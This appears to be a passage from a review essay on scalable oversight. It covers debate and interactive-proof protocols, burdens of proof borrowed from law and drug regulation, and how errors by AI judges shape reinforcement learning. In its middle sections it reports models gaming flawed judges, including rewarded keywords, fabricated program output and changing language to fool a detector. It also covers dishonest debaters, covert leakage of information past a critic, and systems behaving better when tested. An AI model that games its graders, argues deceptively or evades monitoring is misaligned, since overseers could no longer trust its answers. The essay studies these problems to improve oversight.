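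An honest AI can't always shorten its argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation that is short for an AI may become impossibly long when a human must be able to judge every step. Human experts have a similar difficulty. Two honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out had reached about 30 steps when less than half complete. The judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to side with the honest debater on it.

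### Making the claimant find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, relieve the critic of having to find the flaw. The critic only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the claimant has to show that one of those estimates is wrong. If neither side can locate a flaw, the critic wins. A round goes as follows:

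1. The claimant breaks its claim into a few subclaims that together would support it.
2. The critic estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. The claimant picks one subclaim and says whether the critic's estimate for it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way, until the question is simple enough for a human to judge.

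The claimant gains points in proportion to the critic's error if the claimant named the right direction, and loses points if it named the wrong one. The protocol measures errors by comparing the critic's earlier estimates with its later ones, except in the last round, when it compares the critic's estimates with the human's judgement.

Suppose a dishonest claimant splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and nobody can tell which. The critic gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If the claimant picks one and says that 90 percent is too low, it gains 10 points if the subclaim is true and loses 90 if it is false. The subclaim is true nine times out of ten, so on average the claimant gains nothing.

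If all ten subclaims are true and the claimant knows it, the same choice gains 10 points every time, so honesty is rewarded, but only slightly. The critic completely denied a true conclusion, an error of 100 points, but lost only 10 because it spread its doubt over ten subclaims. With 1,000 subclaims, it would have lost 0.1 points.

The protocol therefore protects an honest claimant only if the claimant's argument is stable. Stability is measured by a number, ρ (rho). If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. An argument with ten subclaims that must all be true has a ρ of 10. A lower ρ means a more stable argument, and the operator sets an upper limit on ρ before the debate.

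An honest claimant that keeps within the limit, and knows the answer to every subclaim, can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels of subclaims, whatever the critic does. This is the completeness guarantee. For soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any claimant there is a critic that can hold its average payoff to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly. Soundness does not require stable arguments. A true claim that has only unstable arguments will lose, because the protocol can't tell those arguments from false ones. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three researchers found and fixed before joining as co-authors.)

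The soundness guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still get an individual question wrong. The proof shows that a good critic exists, but it constructs that critic using the true answers, so it gives no practical way to find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the critic's effort as comparable to the claimant's, but their bound includes a factor of 8 to the power of the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

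### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the requirement of stability but drops the critic's estimates. The claimant splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes among them. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit fixed in advance, the claimant loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks one subclaim at random, with more important subclaims more likely to be picked, and the claimant must defend it in the same way. At the end a human judges one small question, and the claimant wins if its answer was right.

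Suppose an AI doing social science research says a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. If it says 66 papers do when most do not, it must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so a critic who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim. If the AI says only 50 papers support the assumption, a single mistake overturns the majority, and the critic has to check all 50 to be certain.

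| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Mistakes needed to overturn it | Chance that one random check finds a mistake | Papers to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 10 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 21 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 48 |

To calculate an argument's sensitivity, ρ, the critic gives each subclaim a weight, so that every set of mistakes that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. With 66 supporting papers, a weight of 1/17 on each is enough, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. If the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, it has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false.

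To catch a false claim, the critic has to pick a false subclaim at each of d levels. If its chance of doing so is at least 1/ρ at each level, a single run catches the false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is at least 1 in 64. A single run is therefore lenient, since the claimant wins unless the critic happens to reach a lie. Repetition makes the rule strict, because after 191 runs the chance of catching a false claim is above 95 percent. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would take nearly a million human judgements instead of 191.

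An honest claimant with a sufficiently robust argument wins every run. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, the guarantees hold for each individual claim, and the critic's strategy doesn't depend on the claimant's. The critic needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. To be right at least 95 percent of the time, a judge needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d answers, which is 58 in this example. This holds even if the judge has an honest critic and can see the whole structure of the argument. The result assumes that the small questions at the end are all different and that every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Changing the burden of persuasion therefore can't make a sensitive argument verifiable with only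 a few human answers. Any better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how human judgement works, and it is unclear what that could be.

The rule can reject true claims whose parts all have to be right. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers are sound and support the assumption, the AI's statement is true, but it will be rejected under any limit below 50. Similarly, a claim that a program has no security holes depends on every part of the program, and a long proof depends on every line. The claimant needs only one sufficiently robust argument for its conclusion, but it may not know one.

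Li and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that we should distrust a conclusion that depends on many uncertain human judgements all being right. This is convincing for a literature review that comes down to one paper. Mathematics is different because its steps need not be uncertain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring claimants to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and debating only the rest. The hardest cases would then be claims like the one about the program, if they depend on many parts and on facts about the world that no proof covers.

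The law also accepts claims that require every part to be true, such as the breach of contract claim that Allen and Stein discuss. But that claim has two parts, so its sensitivity is only 2.

### When the checking budget runs out

Li and colleagues define the truth as whatever the human judge answers, so their judge never makes a mistake. Real judges do make mistakes, which puts honest claimants at risk when runs are repeated. If the judge wrongly rejects a true answer 1 percent of the time, an honest claimant will lose at least one of 191 runs about 85 percent of the time. The judge could forgive an occasional loss, but a false claim may lose as few as 1.6 percent of its runs, which is hard to distinguish from the honest claimant's 1 percent.

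Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, include such slips in their calculations. In their protocol, one AI makes a claim and answers a person's questions, as in consultancy. The person may carry out only a limited number of checks. They reject the claim if any check fails, accept it if enough checks pass, and reject it by default if they run out of checks first.

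Let q be the probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c the probability that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case, every slip lets a false claim through. The chance that a false claim passes is then

1 − c × (1 − q).

Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the claim by 1 divided by this number. The person accepts once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ (delta) is the highest tolerable probability of accepting a false claim. For a δ of 5 percent, the evidence has to reach 20. If a is the probability that an honest AI gives an adequate answer, and the person needs n checks to reach that level, the two guarantees are:

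probability of accepting a false claim ≤ δ

probability of accepting a true claim from an honest AI ≥ (a × c)^n.

If a and c vary between checks, the second bound multiplies the separate values together. The first guarantee holds for any AI, however it adapts its answers to the person's questions. The second requires an honest AI and a budget of at least n checks.

Suppose a false claim passes each check with probability 0.9. The chance that it passes 29 checks is 0.9^29, or 4.7 percent. If the person checking also makes a mistake on 1 percent of checks, that chance rises only to 4.9 percent. But true claims have to pass the same 29 checks. If the AI always answers adequately and every mistake makes a true claim fail, the person will reject 1 − 0.99^29 of true claims, or about 25 percent.

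| Chance that a correct check passes a false claim | Checks needed to keep false acceptance below 5% | True claims rejected if the person slips on 1% of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5% |
| 80% | 14 | 13% |
| 90% | 29 | 25% |
| 99% | 302 | 95% |

Better checks reduce both errors, as better evidence does in a trial. The last row describes an example from Zhang and colleagues, in which an AI says that a conference schedule contains no conflicts. The schedule must meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has to be in two rooms at once, and the organiser checks one at random each time. If only one requirement fails, a check misses it 99 percent of the time, so an organiser with a budget of 20 checks can never accept the schedule, even if it is perfect. The claim is as sensitive as a long proof, since a single failure makes it false. The rule of Li and colleagues would reject it for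 being too sensitive, whereas here it is rejected because the organiser runs out of checks.

The organiser may also want to follow hunches, such as by asking about a speaker who seems overbooked. Zhang and colleagues allow this if random checks still happen with a probability fixed beforehand. Unless the hunches have a known chance of finding an error, only the random checks count as evidence, so an organiser who follows hunches half the time would need about twice as many rounds as one who only checks at random.

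Splitting a task into smaller checks can help if each one is much easier than the whole. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of two large grids of numbers. Redoing the whole multiplication would expose any mistake, unless the person slipped. The other method is five quick random tests, each of which misses a wrong answer up to half the time. Under the assumed rates of human error, the five tests keep false acceptance below 3.3 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for the full multiplication, but they guarantee acceptance of only 91 percent of correct answers, compared with 94 percent. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as they assumed, it would keep false acceptance to about 3.4 percent and guarantee acceptance of almost 97 percent of correct answers. Nobody has measured how often people slip on such checks, so we can't yet tell from the theory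 which method to use.

The 5 percent limit caps the share of false claims that are accepted, but the share of accepted claims that are false also depends on how many of the AI's claims are true. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 claims and 100 are true. With the 29 checks above, the person would accept about 75 true claims and 44 false ones, so 37 percent of the accepted claims would be wrong. If 500 of the claims were true, only 6 percent of the accepted claims would be wrong. Anyone who wants a 91 percent threshold for accepting claims therefore needs to know the base rate of true claims.

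Rejecting a claim by default also doesn't mean it is false. Zhang and colleagues suggest telling the user whether a check failed or the budget ran out. This distinction is clear and useful, unlike the one between Scotland's verdicts of not guilty and not proven. A user who knows that the budget ran out can request more checks.

### Simulations with AI judges

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one language model, the claimant, answers difficult multiple-choice questions and another questions it. They counted how often the judge accepted the claimant's original answer. They used 198 science questions from GPQA Diamond and 513 from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test.

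| Test | Claimant | Judge | True answers accepted | False answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 (57%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
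| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

On the easier test, Haiku accepted true answers more than four times as often as false ones. On the harder test, it accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones, though the difference could be due to chance. A stricter standard would not help there, because the judge can't tell true answers from false ones. Even where the judges could tell the difference, they failed to accept between a quarter and a half of the true answers as first given.

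In two further tests, the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to every GPQA question. In the first, Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. In the second, the researchers also told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku accepted 18, but the difference could again be due to chance.

The simulations show that an AI judge's willingness to challenge an answer is a poor substitute for checks with a known chance of exposing an error. They don't test the mathematical guarantees, because the judges had no prescribed checks and no fixed threshold for evidence.

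### Correct verdicts that mislead

A burden of persuasion applies only to the claim the judge must decide. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, object that an AI can win honestly on that claim and still influence what the judge believes about something else. In their example, an AI correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. By choosing which evidence to present, it also leads the judge to suspect that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which it never had to prove because nobody asked about maintenance.

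They show the effect mathematically in an earlier form of debate, in which the claimant reports a long series of probabilities and the critic may challenge any that is too far off. A claimant that wants to convey the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question can report every probability slightly too high for yes, or slightly too low for no. No single shift is large enough for a challenge to succeed, so the claimant wins about as often as before. But the information builds up at least in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the shift, until the judge's record of the debate reveals most of the answer.

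The practical size of this effect is uncertain. In Holland and colleagues' protocol, a shift must be smaller than 1/2,400 to be sure of being safe, and by a rough calculation, conveying one yes or no would take about a million rounds. The theorem also measures how much the record reveals, not whether the judge forms a false belief. The bridge example is more worrying, because an AI that chooses its evidence can change the judge's impression a great deal in one round. But the example is only an illustration, and Holland and colleagues did not test how strongly such choices sway real judges.

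One proposed partial remedy is to let the critic also challenge a persistent drift in the claimant's reports. Random errors mostly cancel out over many rounds, while deliberate shifts in one direction do not. By averaging over 100 rounds, the critic can detect a shift a tenth as large as it could in a single round. Under this rule, an honest claimant with a true claim still wins at least 60 percent of the time, and a claimant whose shifts are large enough for the averaging to detect wins less than 1 percent of the time. The judge has to do more work, and the guarantee covers only this way of passing information.

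A debate may also force an honest AI to reveal more than it should. Some oversight games provably can't keep the claimant's supporting evidence secret from the judge and the opponent, and *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) extends the proof to debate. A claimant with confidential evidence, such as medical records, may therefore have to choose between disclosing some of it and losing.

### Who is in the position of the accused?

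Rejecting an AI's claim unless it is proved resembles the presumption of innocence. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor makes the claim and asks the court to act on it. An AI that submits an answer for a judge to accept is in the prosecutor's position, even though it is the one answering questions. The accused corresponds to the people who would be harmed by accepting a false claim, such as a patient who would receive the wrong drug.

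Brennan's reasons for protecting defendants don't apply to an AI whose claim is rejected. It doesn't go to prison, and nobody brands it a criminal. It is more like the doctor in Calegari and Sartor's example, an expert who has to show that her work was sound, though the doctor has more to lose because she may have to pay damages.

An AI could more literally be the accused if a monitoring system reported that it had sabotaged its work. A company might reasonably stop using the AI on evidence too weak to convict a person, because stopping is, in Ross's terms, a precaution rather than blame, and the company can reverse it if the report turns out to be wrong.

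False rejection can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. If an AI correctly identifies cancer on a scan, and the doctor ignores the finding because there was no time to finish checking it, the patient goes untreated. In a criminal trial, a wrongful conviction harms the defendant, while a wrongful acquittal mostly endangers other people. Here the same patient bears the risk of both errors, so a strong preference for one error over the other needs some other justification. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, then under Kaplan's formula the doctor should order the biopsy when the probability of cancer is above 20 percent. Requiring proof close to the criminal standard would harm patients.

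The wording of the question also affects whom the rule protects. Suppose a bank asks an AI about a customer's payment, and the evidence is inconclusive. If the AI claims that the payment is fraudulent, the bank rejects the claim and lets the payment through. If the AI claims on the same evidence that the payment is legitimate, the bank rejects that claim too and blocks the payment. Courts avoid this by assigning the burden of proof on each issue before the trial. The woman who shot the robber goes free whether we say that she has not proved self-defence or that the prosecution has not disproved it, because the law has already decided who should lose if the evidence is inconclusive. The bank would likewise have to decide whether to let doubtful payments through before it asked the AI about them.

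## Which of a judge's errors change what an AI learns?

When a developer uses a judge's verdicts to train an AI, one mistaken verdict can affect many later answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning, the AI writes several answers to a question and the judge gives each a reward, say 1 for accepting it and 0 for rejecting it. Training makes the AI more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average and less likely to produce answers like those below it. A false acceptance therefore encourages whatever got the answer accepted, and a false rejection discourages something the AI did right.

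### When does honesty earn more?

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows when errors change the direction of training. Suppose the judge accepts wrong answers at a constant rate a and rejects correct ones at a constant rate b, and the AI is correct with probability p. Its expected reward is

p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a = a + (1 − a − b) × p.

If a + b is below 1, the expected reward rises with p, so training still favours correct answers. With a at 30 percent and b at 40 percent, an AI that improves from 50 to 60 percent correct raises its expected reward from 0.45 to 0.48. With a perfect judge, it would rise from 0.50 to 0.60. If a + b equals 1, right and wrong answers earn the same on average, and above 1, wrong answers earn more. The economists' model of theft contains the same expression, so a percentage point of either error does equal damage there too.

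But a real judge's error rates vary with how the AI argues, because the judge finds some false arguments more convincing than others. Training will push the AI towards whichever style of argument the judge accepts most often. Here are three invented cases.

| Rule | Honest arguments accepted | Best dishonest arguments accepted | Training moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 90% | 95% | Dishonesty |
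| Strict, and harder on dishonest arguments | 60% | 20% | Honesty |
| Strict, and harder on honest arguments | 40% | 70% | Dishonesty |

The second rule still teaches the AI to be honest, even though it rejects four in ten honest arguments. The third rule might come from a judge who rejects any argument that admits a doubt. An honest AI often has to admit doubts that a dishonest one can leave out, so the advantage of dishonesty grows from 5 points to 30. A stricter burden helps only if it brings the acceptance rate of the best dishonest argument below that of the honest one.

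A developer could not see this by counting the judge's errors. Suppose 95 of an AI's 100 arguments are honest and support true claims, and the other 5 are dishonest and support false ones. The judge would make about 14 mistakes under the lax rule and 39 under the second rule. A developer who chose the lax rule because it is more accurate would be training the AI to deceive.

Even when strictness favours honesty, it can reduce how much the AI learns. If the judge rejects every answer to a question, the answers all score the same, and the AI learns nothing from comparing them. A judge who accepts only 2 percent of answers will reject all the answers in a group of eight about 85 percent of the time.

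### Errors at a constant rate

Researchers have mostly studied these errors in programming and arithmetic, where a computer can check the answer and they can then corrupt the verdict on purpose. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on about 10,000 Python problems and varied the two error rates separately. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

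| False acceptances | False rejections | 1 − a − b | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever 1 − a − b was positive, barely changed at zero and lost almost all its ability just below zero. Rad and colleagues also derive mathematically that constant errors slow learning without changing where it ends, so more training can make up for a poor judge. Their runs were too short to confirm this.

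In the two rows where 1 − a − b is 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections, by 1.4 points, probably because the model was usually wrong. Of 1,000 answers at the start, about 128 would be correct. A judge who makes only false rejections, at a rate of 70 percent, accepts 38 of those and no wrong answers. A judge who makes only false acceptances at the same rate accepts all 128 along with 610 wrong ones, so most of the rewards go to wrong answers.

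The comparison reverses if 900 of the 1,000 answers are correct, so which constant error does more harm depends on the base rate. The second judge then rejects just 30 answers, all of them wrong, while the first rejects 630 correct answers. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the speed of learning depends on 1 − a − b divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. By that measure, a model that is right 12.8 percent of the time learns about 2.3 times as fast from the judge who makes only false rejections, while a model that is right 90 percent of the time learns about 2.6 times as fast from the other judge.

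Results from other models are mixed. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two small models to add and subtract decimals. OLMo3-7B ended at 93.5 percent correct with a perfect judge, 87.4 percent with a judge that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, and 80.0 percent with one that rejected half of all correct answers. Qwen3-1.7B did slightly worse with false acceptances, ending at 82.2 percent correct, than with false rejections, where it ended at 84.1 percent.

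The effect of a judge's errors also depends on whether they are grouped by question or scattered across individual answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports that reversing the verdicts on every answer to 20 percent of programming questions lowered the score by less than one point on average, although given the uncertainty the loss could be nearly three. Reversing the verdicts on only 10 percent of answers, chosen one by one, lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

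Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal error rates, but found that their method could not show which of the two errors was worse. Each error applied to a whole group of answers at once. If the judge rejected all the correct answers in a group, every answer scored 0, and if it accepted all the wrong ones, every answer scored 1. Either way, the answers tied and the model learned nothing from them.

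The formula also leaves out differences between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that reversed the verdicts on some mathematics questions. With verdicts reversed on 40 percent of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72 percent correct, compared with 76 percent under accurate verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

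### Errors an AI can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues also gave their judges fixed weaknesses. One accepted any answer containing "Certainly", another accepted any answer containing "python", and a third accepted wrong answers that were close to correct. Two more rejected correct answers for containing or lacking a common formatting mark.

| Judge's weakness | Qwen3-1.7B, correct after training | OLMo3-7B, correct after training |
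|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain the mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that lack the mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |

The word "Certainly" did little harm in itself. The models put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic, but once every answer earned a reward, they had no reason to improve. Rewarding "python" taught them to write something that looked like a computer program and then make up its output. Few answers contained "python" at first, but the models still lost the ability to do the sums.

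False rejections did less damage because the models could learn to avoid what caused them. When the judge rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and went on improving. OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the judge's language detector. This works only if the judge will accept a correct answer in some form, so a model learns nothing about a subject from a judge that rejects every answer in it.

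Two variations made the judge stricter. In one, the judge accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This judge accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted both, but the models ended up worse, probably because the rewards pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. In the other, the judge accepted "python" answers only some of the time. At 80 percent, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 percent, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. The judge still accepted every correct answer. A successful stricter rule would likewise accept the trick less often without penalizing honest work.

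Real judges have weaknesses of this kind. Gupta and Joshi report that simple programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, whereas language models acting as judges tend to accept too much. On one set of mathematics problems, a program had a false acceptance rate of zero and a false rejection rate of 10.4 percent. A language model had a false acceptance rate of 33.6 percent and a false rejection rate of 16.2 percent. Some language models will approve a response containing only a colon. In one training run, 94 percent of the AI's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge rewarded.

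There are exceptions in both directions, and a judge's error rate measured before training may not hold during it. One judge rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a strong one. Plesner and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the computer's verdicts with those of language models. With a small judge, the AI's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the rewards the judge gave kept rising. With a larger judge, the true score reached 0.871. Both judges accepted more than 90 percent of correct answers, but more of the answers the small judge accepted were wrong. They did only one run with each judge, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

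Developers can try to fix a specific weakness in a judge instead of raising the standard for every answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers retrained to reject the meaningless inputs it had been accepting. Its false acceptances fell from an average of 655 per training run to 42, and the collapses they had caused stopped. A new search still found inputs that such retrained judges accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time. Egashira and colleagues instead periodically used a perfect judge. Using it at every tenth step mostly repaired the damage from "Certainly" and from near misses, but they had to use it at every second step to prevent the collapse from "python".

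### Leaving doubtful cases out

The Family Court judge in *Winship* had to rule for one side, but a developer can discard a training question when the judge grading the answer is unsure. Discarding it wastes some computation. Under a strict burden of persuasion, an unsure judge would have to reject the answer, which would discourage the AI from an answer that may have been right.

*When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) compares a selective method of this sort with one that uses most cases and corrects for the judge's known error rates. When false acceptances were the main problem, the selective method used 40 percent of cases and the other used 86 percent, and the trained models' accuracies were 73.8 and 71.8 percent respectively. When false rejections were the main problem, the accuracies were 73.9 and 72.0 percent. The selective method's advantage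 was therefore a modest two percentage points or so in both situations.

Training could also rely on only one kind of verdict. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that when a language model checks its own answers, nearly all the answers it rejects are wrong, but so are many it accepts. If training uses only the rejections, a trick that fools the judge earns no direct reward. The trick could still spread, because making rejected answers rarer makes other answers more common, including those the judge wrongly accepted.

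### Does debate produce better rewards?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic makes a weak judge's verdicts more accurate. A stronger AI answered 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles and defended its answers. In consultancy, the judge heard only from that AI. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed with the answer and why. Unlike in many earlier experiments, no participant had to defend an answer it had not chosen.

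Debate helped in three of the five pairings of AI and judge. In those three, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and false rejections changed little, so 1 − a − b in the formula would rise by about the same amount. Hearing only from the AI that wrote the answer had made judges more likely to agree with it. The critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail.

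In the other two pairings, debate made no significant difference. The critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judges did less checking themselves after hearing from a critic. In a review of correct verdicts by one of these judges, 67–82 percent included an independent check in the consultancy formats, compared with 16–31 percent in the debate formats. Where debate did help, almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

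Elasky and colleagues did not train an AI on these verdicts. The wrong answers in their experiment were ordinary mistakes, and the AI had no practice at getting false answers past this particular judge. A lower average rate of false acceptance is encouraging, but what an AI learns from training depends on the dishonest arguments that work best.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about how persuasive dishonest arguments are before any such training. Four models were asked for their views on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and then debated them. The models won more often when arguing for the side they had consistently taken when asked, which suggests that honest arguments start with an advantage. But when another model compared single arguments for clarity and relevance, it preferred those that went against the recorded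 view of the model that wrote them. A judge who rewarded good presentation might therefore favour arguments that the debaters did not accept.

The same experiments found that speaking second was a strong advantage. When debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in all but one pairing of models. The questions had no correct answers, so the result doesn't show whether false acceptances or false rejections increased. But if the critic always spoke last in an oversight game, this bias would act like a stricter standard of proof for the claimant, and no one would have chosen how strict. The standard would be laxer if the claimant had the last word. Having both sides write at the same time and then swapping the order in which the judge reads their arguments avoids most of the problem.

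### Human judges and a confidence cut-off

People seem to gain more from debate than many AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft, before and after reading the arguments. About half began with a mistaken belief about the subject. Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Consultancy changed it little, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

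One of the two statements was always true, so every wrong choice both accepted a false claim and rejected a true one, and debate reduced both errors together. The final figure is still less than eight points above a coin toss, and debate readers had started from a lower level than the consultancy group. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave a higher figure, 65.3 percent.

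Results for AI judges were inconsistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the subject, it chose correctly 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent afterwards. A judge like that would reward debaters for agreeing with its mistakes.

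None of these three experiments changed which side had the burden of persuasion or told judges to require stronger proof. Carro and colleagues came closest, with an analysis that kept only high-confidence judgments. People who had read a debate on the question they were judging chose correctly 61.3 percent of the time. When their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, they chose correctly 75.0 percent of the time, but only 27.6 percent of their choices met that threshold.

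Suppose a developer rewarded a debater only when the judge chose its side with that much confidence. In 1,000 debates, the true side would earn the reward 207 times instead of 613, and the false side 69 times instead of 387. The true side would therefore earn it three times as often as the false side, instead of 1.6 times as often. This resembles the strict rule that favours honesty, but these debaters did not know about the cut-off and had no training against it. An AI that earned rewards only from very confident judges would have a reason to learn what makes people confident, whether or not its side is true.

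Researchers have begun training AIs through debate. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another study they describe, debate led to less exploitation than ordinary AI feedback did. To test whether a stricter burden of proof helps, researchers could train copies of the same debaters under a lax rule and a strict one, then compare how often the judge accepts the best false arguments each group has learned to make.

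## Should developers have to prove that an AI system is safe?

Releasing an AI system is a bigger decision than accepting one of its answers, because the system may produce millions of answers that nobody checks and may harm people who never chose to use it. Drug regulators face a similar decision about each new medicine, and they choose in advance how often they are willing to approve one that does not work.

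### How regulators approve drugs

Under a 1938 American law, a company could start selling a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set period, usually 60 days. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress reversed the default, so a new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it. To get approval, the company must show that the drug is safe and provide "substantial evidence" that it works.

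The evidence usually comes from trials that assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment. By convention, the result must be strong enough that a useless drug would have only a 2.5 percent chance of producing it by luck. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial detects 80 percent of the drugs that work. If the FDA required one successful trial, it would approve 80 drugs that work and about 22 that don't. It has traditionally asked for two, which would leave 64 drugs that work and, on average, fewer than one that doesn't. But the second trial would raise the number of useful drugs rejected from 20 to 36.

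In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the limit that would minimise the expected harm from both errors. They used American data on the burden of each disease to estimate how bad each error is. In an earlier version covering 25 of the most lethal diseases, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) put the best limit at 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, their example of a terminal illness with no existing therapy, and at 1.2 percent for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

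A hypothetical drug trial shows how much these limits matter. Companies use it to test 100 useful drugs and 100 useless ones. At the usual limit, it detects 80 percent of the useful drugs, and its results follow the same bell curves as those of the imaginary courts.

| Limit on false approvals | Useless drugs approved | Useful drugs rejected | Chance that a drug works if it only just passes |
|---|---|---|---|
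| 1.2% (prostate cancer) | 1 | 29 | 92% |
| 2.5% (usual limit) | 2.5 | 20 | 83% |
| 27.9% (pancreatic cancer) | 28 | 1 | 9% |

In Kaplan's formula, the threshold of 92 percent implies that approving a useless drug is about 11 times as bad as rejecting a useful one, which is close to Blackstone's ratio. The threshold of 9 percent implies almost the reverse. (The example keeps the trial the same size, whereas the best design might also change the number of patients.)

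A limit of 27.9 percent looks less attractive if few of the drugs that companies test work. If only 100 of 1,000 worked, the FDA would approve about 99 useful drugs and 251 useless ones, and doctors would have trouble telling them apart. A lax limit might also encourage companies to test weaker candidates. Regulators could take the base rate into account by estimating the probability that a drug works. FDA guidance discusses Bayesian methods, which can do this, as support for a trial's main conclusion.

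A drug company can run a trial and count how many patients recover, but an AI developer can't test for the worst outcomes by releasing a system a thousand times and counting the disasters. An AI system may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test.

### The case for putting the burden on developers

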